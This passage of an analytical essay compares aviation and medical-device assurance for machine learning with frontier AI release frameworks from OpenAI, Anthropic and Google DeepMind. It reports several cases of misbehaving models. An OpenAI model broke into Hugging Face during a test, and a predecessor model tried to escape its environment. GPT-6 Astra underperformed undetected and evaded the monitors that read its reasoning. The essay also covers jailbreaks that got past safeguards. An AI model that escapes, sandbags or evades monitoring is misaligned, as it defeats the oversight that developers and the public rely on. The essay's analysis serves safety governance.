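where N is the number of training examples, d measures the complexity of the type of model, and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. Take a fairly small network with d = 10,000, a million training examples and δ = 0.001. The formula gives 0.23. A network that made no mistakes at all in training could still be wrong 23 per cent of the time in service, as far as this guarantee goes. With 100 million examples, the figure is still about 3 per cent. EASA concedes that for large models such as neural networks these limits are often too loose to be useful without an unreasonable amount of data.

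Applicants can get a tighter limit from the test set. With a million independent examples and the same δ, a standard calculation limits the gap to about 0.2 percentage points. This holds only if the examples come from the same mix of conditions as real flights, and EASA says checking this is case-by-case work that usually needs a lot of expert judgement. EASA also notes that nobody can list every possible background in an image.

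EASA wants engineers to verify that a model is stable across its whole domain, so that a small disturbance to the input does not greatly change its output. For an image network, engineers can only test samples, because current mathematical proofs cover small regions around particular inputs. The proofs for ACAS Xu covered larger regions because those networks have five inputs and 300 units, whereas an image network has a separate input for every pixel.

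A supporter of the process can reply that it was never meant to depend on the network alone. Hawkins and colleagues allow a team to ask less of the learned component if a conventional component or a person can catch its mistakes. EASA restricts unsupervised learning, in which a model finds patterns in unlabelled data, to components at the low end of the criticality scale, partly because its generalisation is harder to verify. Conventional software has a similar gap, since nobody has shown what failure rate results from complying with DO-178C.

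This reply is convincing for collision avoidance, where engineers can use the original table to find the network's errors before flight. It is much weaker for the runway camera, because a backup can detect that the network has missed a runway only by locating the runway in some other way. Satellite positioning might do this, but the camera is most useful where satellite signals fail, and there it would have no backup.

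### Changing a model after approval

Some models can keep adjusting their weights in service, which engineers call online learning. In its 2024 concept paper, EASA told applicants to confirm that their systems cannot do this, and said it would not yet accept applications for systems that can. Test results apply only to the set of weights that was tested, so if a hundred aircraft each learned from their own flights, the airline would soon have a hundred different, untested models.

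Changes in the world, such as new runway lights or a new type of camera, can make a frozen model's training data out of date. EASA's approach is to monitor recorded data for this drift. A team that wants a different model has to establish which steps it must repeat. For example, a manufacturer that wants to use an approved function at another airport has to revisit the domain, the data and the tests, but can normally keep the network's design.

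The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has gone further and approves some changes to medical devices before anyone has made them. A manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan along with the device. Congress gave the FDA explicit authority for this in December 2022, and the FDA's final guidance for AI-enabled devices followed in December 2024. A plan has three parts:

- a description of the modifications, which lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make;
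- a modification protocol, which sets out how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result against fixed criteria and release the update;
- an impact assessment, which weighs the benefits and risks of each change and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

The FDA illustrated the idea in a 2019 discussion paper with software that monitors intensive-care patients and sounds an alarm when they become unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain the software on more data to reduce false alarms without missing more emergencies. If the new version meets the agreed criteria, the manufacturer can release it without another review. If the retrained software can also predict instability 15 minutes ahead, the manufacturer cannot advertise or rely on that under the plan, because it is a new claim that the FDA has not assessed, and clinicians would use the device differently.

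EASA's 2024 paper excluded continued learning, but the FDA's guidance allows it within limits, including updates that software makes automatically. Under such a plan the gate moves earlier. The regulator approves a procedure and its pass marks, and the manufacturer later decides whether each new model has passed. The criteria are still set before the results are seen, but the release decision is no longer independent of the manufacturer.

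### Other methods and the state of the rules

AMLAS, which Hawkins and colleagues developed at the University of York, covers much of the same work in six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data management, model learning, model verification and deployment. At the end of each stage, the team fills in part of a safety case. The method starts from the hazards of the whole system. For instance, a self-driving car's overall requirements might mean that its detector must locate every pedestrian on or near a crossing from 50 metres away.

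AMLAS is stricter than EASA about who sees the verification data. EASA requires separate test data. AMLAS also calls for the people collecting verification data to look for realistic ways to break the model, and to hide the data from the developers. A developer who knows that the verification set is full of icy roads can train for icy roads, and the results will then reveal little about how the model handles other unusual conditions.

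In December 2024, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800, which extends two car safety standards to AI. ISO 26262 mainly addresses faults in a car's electronics, and its companion, ISO 21448, addresses systems that work as designed but misread a situation. ISO/PAS 8800 covers safety requirements, data sets, testing, the safety argument and monitoring after sale. It is a "publicly available specification", which is more provisional than a full international standard.

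Aviation still lacks an equivalent. Since 2019, a joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, has worked on a machine-learning standard to be numbered ARP6983 and ED-324. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August and September 2025. At the time, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish the standard in June 2026, but they missed that date. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the committee's web page, lists the standard as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. Supporting reports, including one on reinforcement learning, are due in June 2027.

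EASA's binding rules are also unfinished. In November 2025 it published a first proposal, which it describes as a response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. The proposal sets general standards for systems that assist people or work alongside them. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported on 10 September that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to the comments. A second proposal will apply the standards to particular areas of aviation.

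| Method | Field | Status | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA's W-shaped process | European aviation | Guidance since 2021; binding rules at the proposal stage | A second round of verification on the target computer |
| AMLAS | Autonomous systems in any industry | Voluntary guidance since 2021 | A safety case built stage by stage, with hidden verification data |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Road vehicles | Provisional specification since 2024 | A link between AI errors and existing car safety standards |
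| ARP6983/ED-324 | Aircraft and ground systems | Draft, due 31 December 2026 | An industry standard to support certification |

### How far the method reaches

These methods work best for a narrow model with a limited range of inputs. Hawkins and colleagues wrote AMLAS mainly for models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before use. EASA's 2024 paper covered machine learning that assists people and works with them, and left large language models for later. EASA (2026) has since proposed a third issue of the paper, which was open for comments until 12 August and adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that may operate with no human present. Ryan reports that large language models were still among the research topics at EASA's September 2026 conference.

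Developers of a general-purpose model cannot complete the first step, because they cannot write a comparable operational design domain. The collision-avoidance network takes in a few numbers with known limits, whereas a chatbot's users can type anything. Without such a domain, developers cannot measure how complete the training data is, and no test set can cover "the whole domain".

EASA's rules for ready-made models require a company that buys a model and needs only some of its functions to analyse the others and prepare to deactivate them. This is reasonable for an image model that recognises both aircraft and drones when the customer needs only aircraft. It is another obstacle for a large language model, which has no complete list of functions to analyse. Developers can still freeze the model's weights and keep its test data separate, but neither step provides a specification of its functions.

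General-purpose models may still be usable in safety-critical work if people check their output. In its September 2026 paper, EASA suggests that an approved organisation may not need to qualify an AI tool if someone fully and independently verifies the tool's output. For example, an engineer could have a language model draft test cases for the wheels-up warning and review each one before using it. The assurance then depends on the engineer continuing to review the test cases carefully.

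## The case for tying release to measured capability

Frontier developers mostly accept that they cannot write the kind of specification an aircraft maker starts from. Instead, they name in advance a few abilities that would make a model dangerous, train the model, measure whether it has them, and release it only with safeguards that match the result.

A capability threshold describes something a model must not be able to do unless protections are in place, whereas a conventional requirement describes what a system must do, such as sounding a warning within one second. Developers base a threshold on a study of the harm, so they can write it without knowing what else the model will be able to do. For example, a biologist can explain what stops an amateur from making a dangerous virus long before anyone trains a model that removes that obstacle.

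The approach also keeps precautions in proportion to risk. If a model could not cause severe harm even without safeguards, its developer can release it with few precautions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) acknowledges that the company had until then relied on its models being this limited, and that they would soon be too capable for that. Above a capability threshold, the case for release depends on the safeguards. Missing a dangerous ability in testing is therefore a serious mistake, because the model is then released without the protections it needs.

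### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI (2023) published the first version of its framework in December. It applied the second version, from April 2025, to its most dangerous model so far. This version covers "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that does economic damage worth hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability, each with two thresholds.

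| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important security flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal |
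| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by sustaining progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months |

OpenAI requires stronger security during development for a model that reaches High capability. If that capability is in biology or cybersecurity, the model also needs safeguards against misuse before release. At Critical capability, OpenAI requires safeguards during development as well, whether or not it plans to release the model. Until it has specified what those safeguards must achieve, its rule is to "halt further development".

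OpenAI first runs automated tests, having set in advance the score on each that would suggest the model may have crossed a capability threshold. To find the model's full ability, testers use its strongest settings, the best available supporting software and a version that rarely refuses requests. They still treat the result as a lower bound, since somebody may later find a better way to use the model. The scores go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI staff, which can ask for deeper studies such as laboratory trials or attacks by outside experts. If the model has crossed a threshold, a second report describes how the harm could happen, what each safeguard does about it and how much risk remains.

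The group makes recommendations, and the chief executive or a designee decides. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members and chair, and can decide without waiting for its advice. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. For major releases, OpenAI publishes its test results and its reasons, redacted where it thinks necessary.

Under its 2023 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI scored a model again with its safeguards switched on and could release it only if the result was "medium" or lower. The 2025 version replaced that fixed limit with OpenAI's judgement that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI now calls the earlier scoring method flawed and assesses each safeguard separately. This makes technical sense, because a model that refuses a tester's questions may still answer someone more persistent. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness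 Framework*, a critique published soon afterwards, objected that the company states no level of assurance for its safeguards, which leaves little for anyone to hold it to.

OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion, as Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. The company argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and was better handled through rules on how people use its products. In May 2026 it returned to the subject in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), which explains how it complies with Californian and European law. That document covers harmful manipulation, loss of control, and any single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. OpenAI described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

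### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's policy dates from September 2023 and has changed more. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the latest version on 2 December. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds, which a model reaches if it can:

- significantly help people with a basic technical education to make and use chemical or biological weapons of a known kind;
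- replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon of this kind;
- plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely, because people rely on it heavily and give it access to sensitive systems;
- automate or dramatically speed up the work of leading research teams, which Anthropic currently assesses only for AI research.

A model meets the last of these thresholds if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as met if the pace of AI progress doubles and automated research is a plausible cause. If developers normally triple their computing power and the efficiency of their methods each year, the combined yearly gain is 3 × 3 = 9 times. Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times.

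For each threshold, Anthropic sets out what it plans to do itself and what it thinks every frontier developer should do, and the two can differ a good deal. For new biological weapons, it recommends that the industry make even well-resourced attackers unlikely to succeed at theft or misuse. Anthropic itself plans to extend protections at least as strong as its current ones to more uses, and to propose ways for governments to detect such threats early.

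The February 2026 revision introduced this split. Under the earlier policy, Anthropic had promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place before a model reached the next level. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, reports that the company dropped this promise but did not lower any existing protection. Anthropic argues that a careful developer who stops alone may let the least careful ones set the pace, and also loses the chance to do safety research on the strongest models.

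It had also become harder to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Two weeks before the revision, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached one of the old thresholds for AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The new policy states that Anthropic cannot specify in advance which tests will settle the question, and calls for a strong argument that the risk is low.

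The Anthropic employee who led the change defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writing that some of the old requirements had distorted the company's safety work. Zvi's commentary on the revision, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now gave no weight to any laboratory's promises. The critics are right that the revision removed something important. A gate needs at least one result that stops the project, and the old policy named one before anybody knew which model would produce it. Anthropic still commits to delay if it has a model that meets the automated-research threshold and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, but that condition will seldom hold while several companies are releasing models of similar ability.

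Anthropic remains free to stop voluntarily. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up.

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its released models and some internal ones. It publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. Staff experts draft each report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and how to proceed with development and release. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that elects board members. If the argument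 for going ahead relies heavily on competitors posing similar risks anyway, the board and the trust must approve the report.

The trust can also demand an outside review and must approve the reviewers. Anthropic has to commission a full review only when a report covers a model above the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. The reviewers receive the report up to a week after the board does and have 30 days to comment, so they may finish after the company has acted.

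Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* resembles a safety case. Its analysis of misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend, has eight main claims with supporting claims. The claims use terms such as "low" and "very unlikely", whereas an aircraft maker would have to give a failure rate. The report also lists changes to two of the thresholds since the previous report.

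### Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

The third version of Google DeepMind's framework, issued in September 2025, sets "critical capability levels" for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and the acceleration or automation of AI research. It also has exploratory levels for models that might reason well enough to undermine human control. Google DeepMind added manipulation to its list five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own, so two leading developers disagreed about which capabilities should be subject to a gate.

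Google DeepMind's tests have "alert thresholds", meant to give warning before a model reaches a critical level of capability. For each level, the company recommends a degree of protection against theft, with the strictest for models that could automate AI research. Before a model that has reached a critical level goes on general release, its developers must write a safety case, and an internal governance body must find it adequate. For some levels, the same applies to large-scale internal use. No outside body has a stated power to overrule the decision. The company publishes results in reports that accompany its models, and plans to tell governments if a model that has reached a critical level poses a serious and unmitigated risk to public safety.

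### How OpenAI decided to release GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI could not rule out Critical cybersecurity ability in an unreleased model, Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and expert opinion. Although it had not confirmed that Astra was over the threshold, it treated the uncertainty as reason enough to act. It stopped internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, began monitoring every use of the model as an agent (a system that takes actions by itself), and arranged for government agencies and selected safety organisations to test it.

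Another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, while taking a cybersecurity test. On 18 August, OpenAI cited both events in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which announced a temporary slowdown in training and a rewrite of the Preparedness Framework. The new framework is meant to combine monitoring, security and alignment (getting models to behave as their developers intend) throughout training and deployment. OpenAI told reporters that the changes were part of a broader tightening of standards, not just a reaction to the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

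The breach exposed a weakness in any system that matches protection to measured ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that nobody was monitoring the model that escaped because the company had underestimated what it could do. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, adds that the monitoring OpenAI now requires for its most capable models takes about 20 per cent more computing power. That overhead gives a developer good reason to reserve the best protection for models it believes are dangerous, so a dangerous model that it underestimates gets less protection.

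OpenAI then had to find out how capable Astra was. The model scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a set of problems in which a model turns known security flaws into working attacks. But a perfect score cannot show how much further the model's ability extends, and Astra might have seen some of the answers in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs programs embedded in web pages. Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

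Experts also had Astra attack a well-defended browser and operating system. When the browser opened a file, Astra's attack escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the computer. In the operating system, Astra combined several flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra was the first model to meet the Critical threshold.

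The threshold refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", but the expert tests OpenAI described involved only one browser and one operating system. A company that wanted to avoid the threshold's requirements could have argued that two systems are not many. OpenAI chose the more cautious reading, although this put it at some disadvantage.

The same announcement set out what the safeguards had to achieve. They must robustly prevent malicious users from exploiting unknown flaws in critical systems or carrying out complete attacks on well-defended targets. They must also rapidly detect and contain harmful actions that the model takes on its own initiative. OpenAI gave this evidence, among other things:

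| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused forbidden cybersecurity requests written to get round its safeguards | 59% | 91.5% |
| Tried to break into surrounding systems when its assigned task was very hard or impossible | 56% of tests | None |

A refusal rate of 91.5 per cent means that about one request in 12 succeeded. If attempts were independent, a user who made ten would have a roughly 59 per cent chance (1 − 0.915¹⁰) of getting at least one forbidden answer. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other protections, including programs that screen conversations and staff who investigate suspicious accounts. Still, with this refusal rate, the case for release could not depend on refusals alone. OpenAI also restricted Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers and planned to widen access later for defensive work.

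OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, four weeks after the first warning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published that day, weakened the company's case by reporting that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read. Astra could deliberately perform badly without being detected when testers told it to, and it sometimes evaded the monitors while carrying out sabotage. OpenAI pointed out that it had mostly seen this when it instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke security rules less often overall than its predecessor. Six days later, OpenAI revised the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its full safety report, to add that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting.

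### How this compares with an engineering gate

OpenAI wrote some of the criteria for Astra well before it had any results, but the most important ones came late or left much to judgement.

| Part of the decision | When OpenAI set it | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Critical threshold for cybersecurity | By April 2025 | Words that need interpreting, such as "many" |
| Test scores that signal a possible crossing | Before testing, under the framework | Numbers, absent from the September announcement |
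| Standard for safeguards at Critical | After the first warning about Astra | A description in words |
| Result that each safeguard must achieve | Required by the framework, date not announced | Absent from the September announcement |
| Whether the remaining risk is acceptable | At the time of the decision | Judgement |

OpenAI had expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical. Instead, it announced the rewrite 11 days after the warning about Astra and released the model 16 days after that, still using the 2025 thresholds. Its defenders can argue that the rule to halt development applied only until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards, which it did during August while much of the work on Astra was on hold. Even so, the people who wrote the standard already had the model. The standard they chose may be sensible, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the model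 influenced it.

The safeguard results raise the same doubt. Under the framework, OpenAI is supposed to choose a measure and a threshold for each safeguard's effectiveness. It announced that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the forbidden requests, but did not say what percentage would have been too low. Publishing that threshold before the test would have taken little effort and made the result much more convincing.

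Anthropic has shown that this is possible for a narrower goal. In February 2026, it set a target of developing an internal method for bypassing its chemical and biological safeguards that would match or beat the combined results of all the outside researchers in its reward scheme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met the target in October, nearly three months early, after comparing its automated system's results with theirs. Anthropic judged its own success, but readers can compare the claim with a target it had already published.

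None of the three companies gives the final decision to someone independent of the developer. NASA's decision authorities are insiders too, but NASA funds its technical critics separately. At OpenAI, leaders appoint the people who advise them on safety. The board's power to reverse a decision is a better check, though the announcement about Astra left out what the board did, who made the final decision and what the Safety Advisory Group had recommended. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company. Their assessments can make the evidence more independent, but OpenAI still makes the final decision.

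OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection, provided that OpenAI announces the change, judges that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remains more protective than its rival. In aviation, the regulator holds all manufacturers to the same limit on fatal failures, so one cannot accept a higher rate because another has. Anthropic concludes in its policy that outside bodies should ultimately decide which developers' safety arguments are good enough.

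### The objection from established risk management

Siméon Campos, who founded the research organisation SaferAI, argued in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023) that these frameworks skip basic steps of risk management. Risk managers in other industries decide how much risk is tolerable, search systematically for ways things could go wrong, estimate how likely each one is, and then show that their precautions bring the total risk below the limit. Aviation's limit on catastrophic failures sets how much risk is tolerable. OpenAI defines how large a harm must be to count as severe, but not what probability of such harm would be unacceptable. Without that probability, two people can agree on all the evidence about a model and still disagree about whether it has passed.

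Developers reply that nobody can yet estimate these probabilities well. There is no record of AI-assisted pandemics from which to calculate a rate, and attackers change their methods when defenders improve. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) largely supports this view. It recommends that companies state how much risk they would accept and use that to set their capability thresholds. But it recommends that they base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds, because these are easier to assess reliably.

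Anthropic can also cite its own experience with precise rules. Its first policy called for tests every three months and a safety margin large enough to cover a sixfold increase in the effective computing power behind a model. In October 2024, it reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that one set of tests had not been designed to establish the margin, which its methods could not predict with confidence anyway. It concluded that the policy needed more flexibility and lengthened the interval to six months. But outsiders learned of these lapses only because the rules were precise enough for a breach to be clear, and a company that promises a "strong argument" will rarely have a comparable lapse to report.

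The developers' reply is convincing about the probability of a catastrophe but much less so about safeguards. A company can decide how many hours a skilled team must spend attacking a model without success before release, even if it does not know how many terrorists will try to misuse it. It can choose and publish that number, then run the test, with an afternoon's planning and a few weeks' work. An engineer from any of the older industries would recognise this requirement as a gate.

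## The case for releasing in steps and learning from use

Freezing the design first and measuring capability both depend on evidence that engineers gather before release. Supporters of staged release think this evidence will always miss something important, because real users try things that no tester imagined. They would give a model to a small group, watch how it is used, fix the problems they find and then admit a larger group. A mistake then harms fewer people than in a single large release, and the developer can return to the previous stage.

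OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* argues for releasing AI in steps, which it calls "iterative deployment". OpenAI once expected AI to jump suddenly from solving toy problems to changing the world. Developers would then learn little from today's models about the dangerous one to come, and would prepare best by treating every model with more caution than it seemed to need. OpenAI now expects a long series of gradually more useful systems, so developers can learn from each one how to make the next one safe. It concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety", and adds that gradual release gives society time to adapt.

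This conclusion depends on progress being gradual, but some abilities have arrived quickly. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla fixed 271 security flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Claude Mythos Preview. That was more than ten times as many as Mozilla had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6, so experience with the older model would have been a poor guide to the new one. OpenAI cautions that lessons from earlier models are useful but not definitive.

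### GPT-2, an early staged release

OpenAI released GPT-2, a model that continues whatever text it receives, in four steps in 2019. The company feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam, so in February it published only the smallest version, with 124 million weights. It released versions with 355 million weights in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November.

Between releases, OpenAI and outside researchers studied how people might misuse the model. In one survey, readers rated the credibility of the largest version's text at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next largest, so the final release added little to the danger of convincing fakes. Other researchers found that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95 per cent of the largest version's text. By November, OpenAI had seen no strong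 evidence of misuse.

OpenAI now cites GPT-2 as an example of "outsized caution". The lack of misuse is consistent with that judgement, but also with the delay having worked. OpenAI could not have withdrawn any version after publishing its weights. It could only withhold the next one, but in August 2019 two recent graduates published their own recreation of the largest model.

### How developers control access

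Most frontier developers now keep the weights on computers they control, and users send requests over the internet. This lets the developer decide who gets access at each step. It can also record how often its safeguards block a request, how people try to get round them and what harm the model does. If something goes wrong, the developer can switch the model off or restore an earlier version, as OpenAI did in 2025 when an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering.

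A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up this control. Anyone can copy the weights, run the model unobserved and retrain it to remove its safeguards. The developer cannot delete copies on other people's computers.

Even with full control, a small release reveals only fairly common problems. Suppose a model causes a harm once in a million conversations. A trial of 10,000 conversations has about a 1 per cent chance of revealing it (1 − 0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰), while a public release with 100 million conversations would produce about 100 cases. Developers will therefore discover many rare harms only after the full public release, when they must rely on monitoring and rollback to limit the damage.

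### From Claude Mythos Preview to Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's release of its Mythos models in 2026 is a well-documented recent example.

| Date | Who had access | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview: 11 partner organisations and more than 40 others | To let defenders fix software before attackers had similar models |
| 2 June | Mythos Preview: about 150 more organisations, in over 15 countries | To protect systems where an attack could be catastrophic |
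| 9 June | Fable 5: the public. Mythos 5: existing partners | Anthropic judged its new safeguards strong enough |
| 12 June | Nobody, for either new model | A US government order |
| 1 July | Fable 5: the public. Mythos 5: some US organisations | The government had lifted the order |

Anthropic called the first step Project Glasswing. It wanted the organisations behind the most important software to use Mythos Preview first, because the model was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting security flaws. Simon Willison, an independent software developer, thought the restriction sounded necessary (*Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, 2026). Others suspected that the announcement was marketing, and InfoQ (2026) described a Reddit discussion in which commenters compared it with OpenAI's handling of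 GPT-2.

By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. In a separate scan of open-source software, reviewers checked 1,752 flaws that the model had rated as serious and confirmed that 90.6 per cent were real and 62.4 per cent were serious. The more useful discovery was that people could not repair flaws as fast as the model found them, so Anthropic shifted its support from finding flaws towards fixing them. Laboratory tests could have measured the model's skill, but not how many flaws programmers could repair.

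The first step was much less informative about safeguards, because vetted defenders have little reason to attack them. Anthropic planned to try new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model first, so an early failure would do less harm.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards. Smaller AI systems called classifiers look for potentially dangerous requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry and pass them to a weaker model. At launch this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. Anthropic also began keeping records of all use for 30 days to catch attacks spread over many requests. Before launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a "universal jailbreak", a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

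Three days after the launch, the US government learned that researchers at Amazon had got past some of the safeguards. It ordered Anthropic to deny access to foreign nationals. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that a narrow bypass did not justify recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people.

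Anthropic later found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws. It still trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also blocked harmless programming requests more often, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that the public got Fable 5 back after 18 days.

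Rollback worked in the sense that Anthropic could withdraw the model the same day. But the company and the government had no agreed rule for when to withdraw a model. Anthropic and its partners began drafting a scale for the severity of a bypass only afterwards. The scale covers how much ability the bypass unlocks, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easily someone could use it and how easily others could discover it.

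Anthropic then relaxed some safeguards. According to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), an August update cut the number of biology requests that Fable 5 passed to a weaker model by about 85 per cent. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports about 60 per cent fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code, its programming tool. One reason is that the new version is allowed to look for security flaws, though not to write attacks that exploit them.

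Starting strict and loosening later is safer than the reverse, but it biases what a developer learns from use. Users complain when a classifier blocks a harmless question, while those who get dangerous help keep quiet, so the developer will hear much more about safeguards that are too strict than about those that are too weak. Anthropic checked that its revised biology classifier still caught harmful requests, and it may find some misuse in its records. It needs to keep looking for misuse deliberately, since ordinary feedback will seldom reveal it.

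### Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon

Google took a similar route with Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced on 30 September 2026. "Safely releasing frontier capabilities at this level requires a phased approach," its chief AI architect wrote in a post quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. The first outside users were cyber defenders in Google's Fairwind Program. *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (Zorz, 2026) reported that they and Google's own teams would get a version without the usual cybersecurity restrictions. The whole program has over 650 partners, according to ThreatCluster's *Google Launches Fairwind Program with Advanced Cyber AI Models* (2026), though the number that received Argon may differ.

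Schenck (2026) reported in *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* that Google was still adjusting Argon's safeguards in response to early testers and would widen access once it was satisfied that the model was robust enough. On 13 October, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers in *Gemini 4 Argon*.

The head start lasted thirteen days, but serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks on average to patch. At that rate, a flaw that Argon found on its first day would still have been unpatched when the public got the model. The public's protection therefore depended much more on Argon's safeguards than on the delay.

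Google introduced its next model, Gemini 4 Carbon, on 28 October. Google again limited access to trusted defenders, as The Culled Criterion's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Carbon for Cyber Defense* (2026) reported.

### Each step as a gate

Every decision to admit a larger group of users is a go/no-go decision, and a developer can write criteria for it in advance, as NASA does for a design review. Aircraft and medical device makers also learn from use, through fault reports and monitoring, but they try to settle most questions before anyone depends on the product. Staged release leaves many of those questions to be answered through use.

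In April, Anthropic said it hoped to offer models as capable as Mythos to everyone once it had safeguards that could reliably prevent misuse. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) stated that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built the "highly robust safeguards" this required. A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 and described its safeguards as robust enough.

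Anthropic may have completed the decisive tests during that week. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Dianne Na Penn, the company's head of product management for research, attributed the timing to "feeling more confident with our safety guardrails". That confidence is hard to check from outside because, as with Astra's refusal rate, readers had no published pass mark to compare the results with. They therefore cannot tell whether Anthropic had always meant to accept partial progress towards a universal jailbreak.

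### Who takes the risk and who gets the benefit

Early users know they are trying something new, but some of the volunteers who maintain open-source software had to deal with Project Glasswing's findings without having joined it. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. Some asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time. People who used the software remained exposed until maintainers patched the flaws.

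Anthropic argues that the flaws already existed and that attackers would soon be able to find them, since it expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to 12 months. It also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. The argument for starting early is a good one, but neither it nor the money gives the volunteers any say in how fast the reports arrive.

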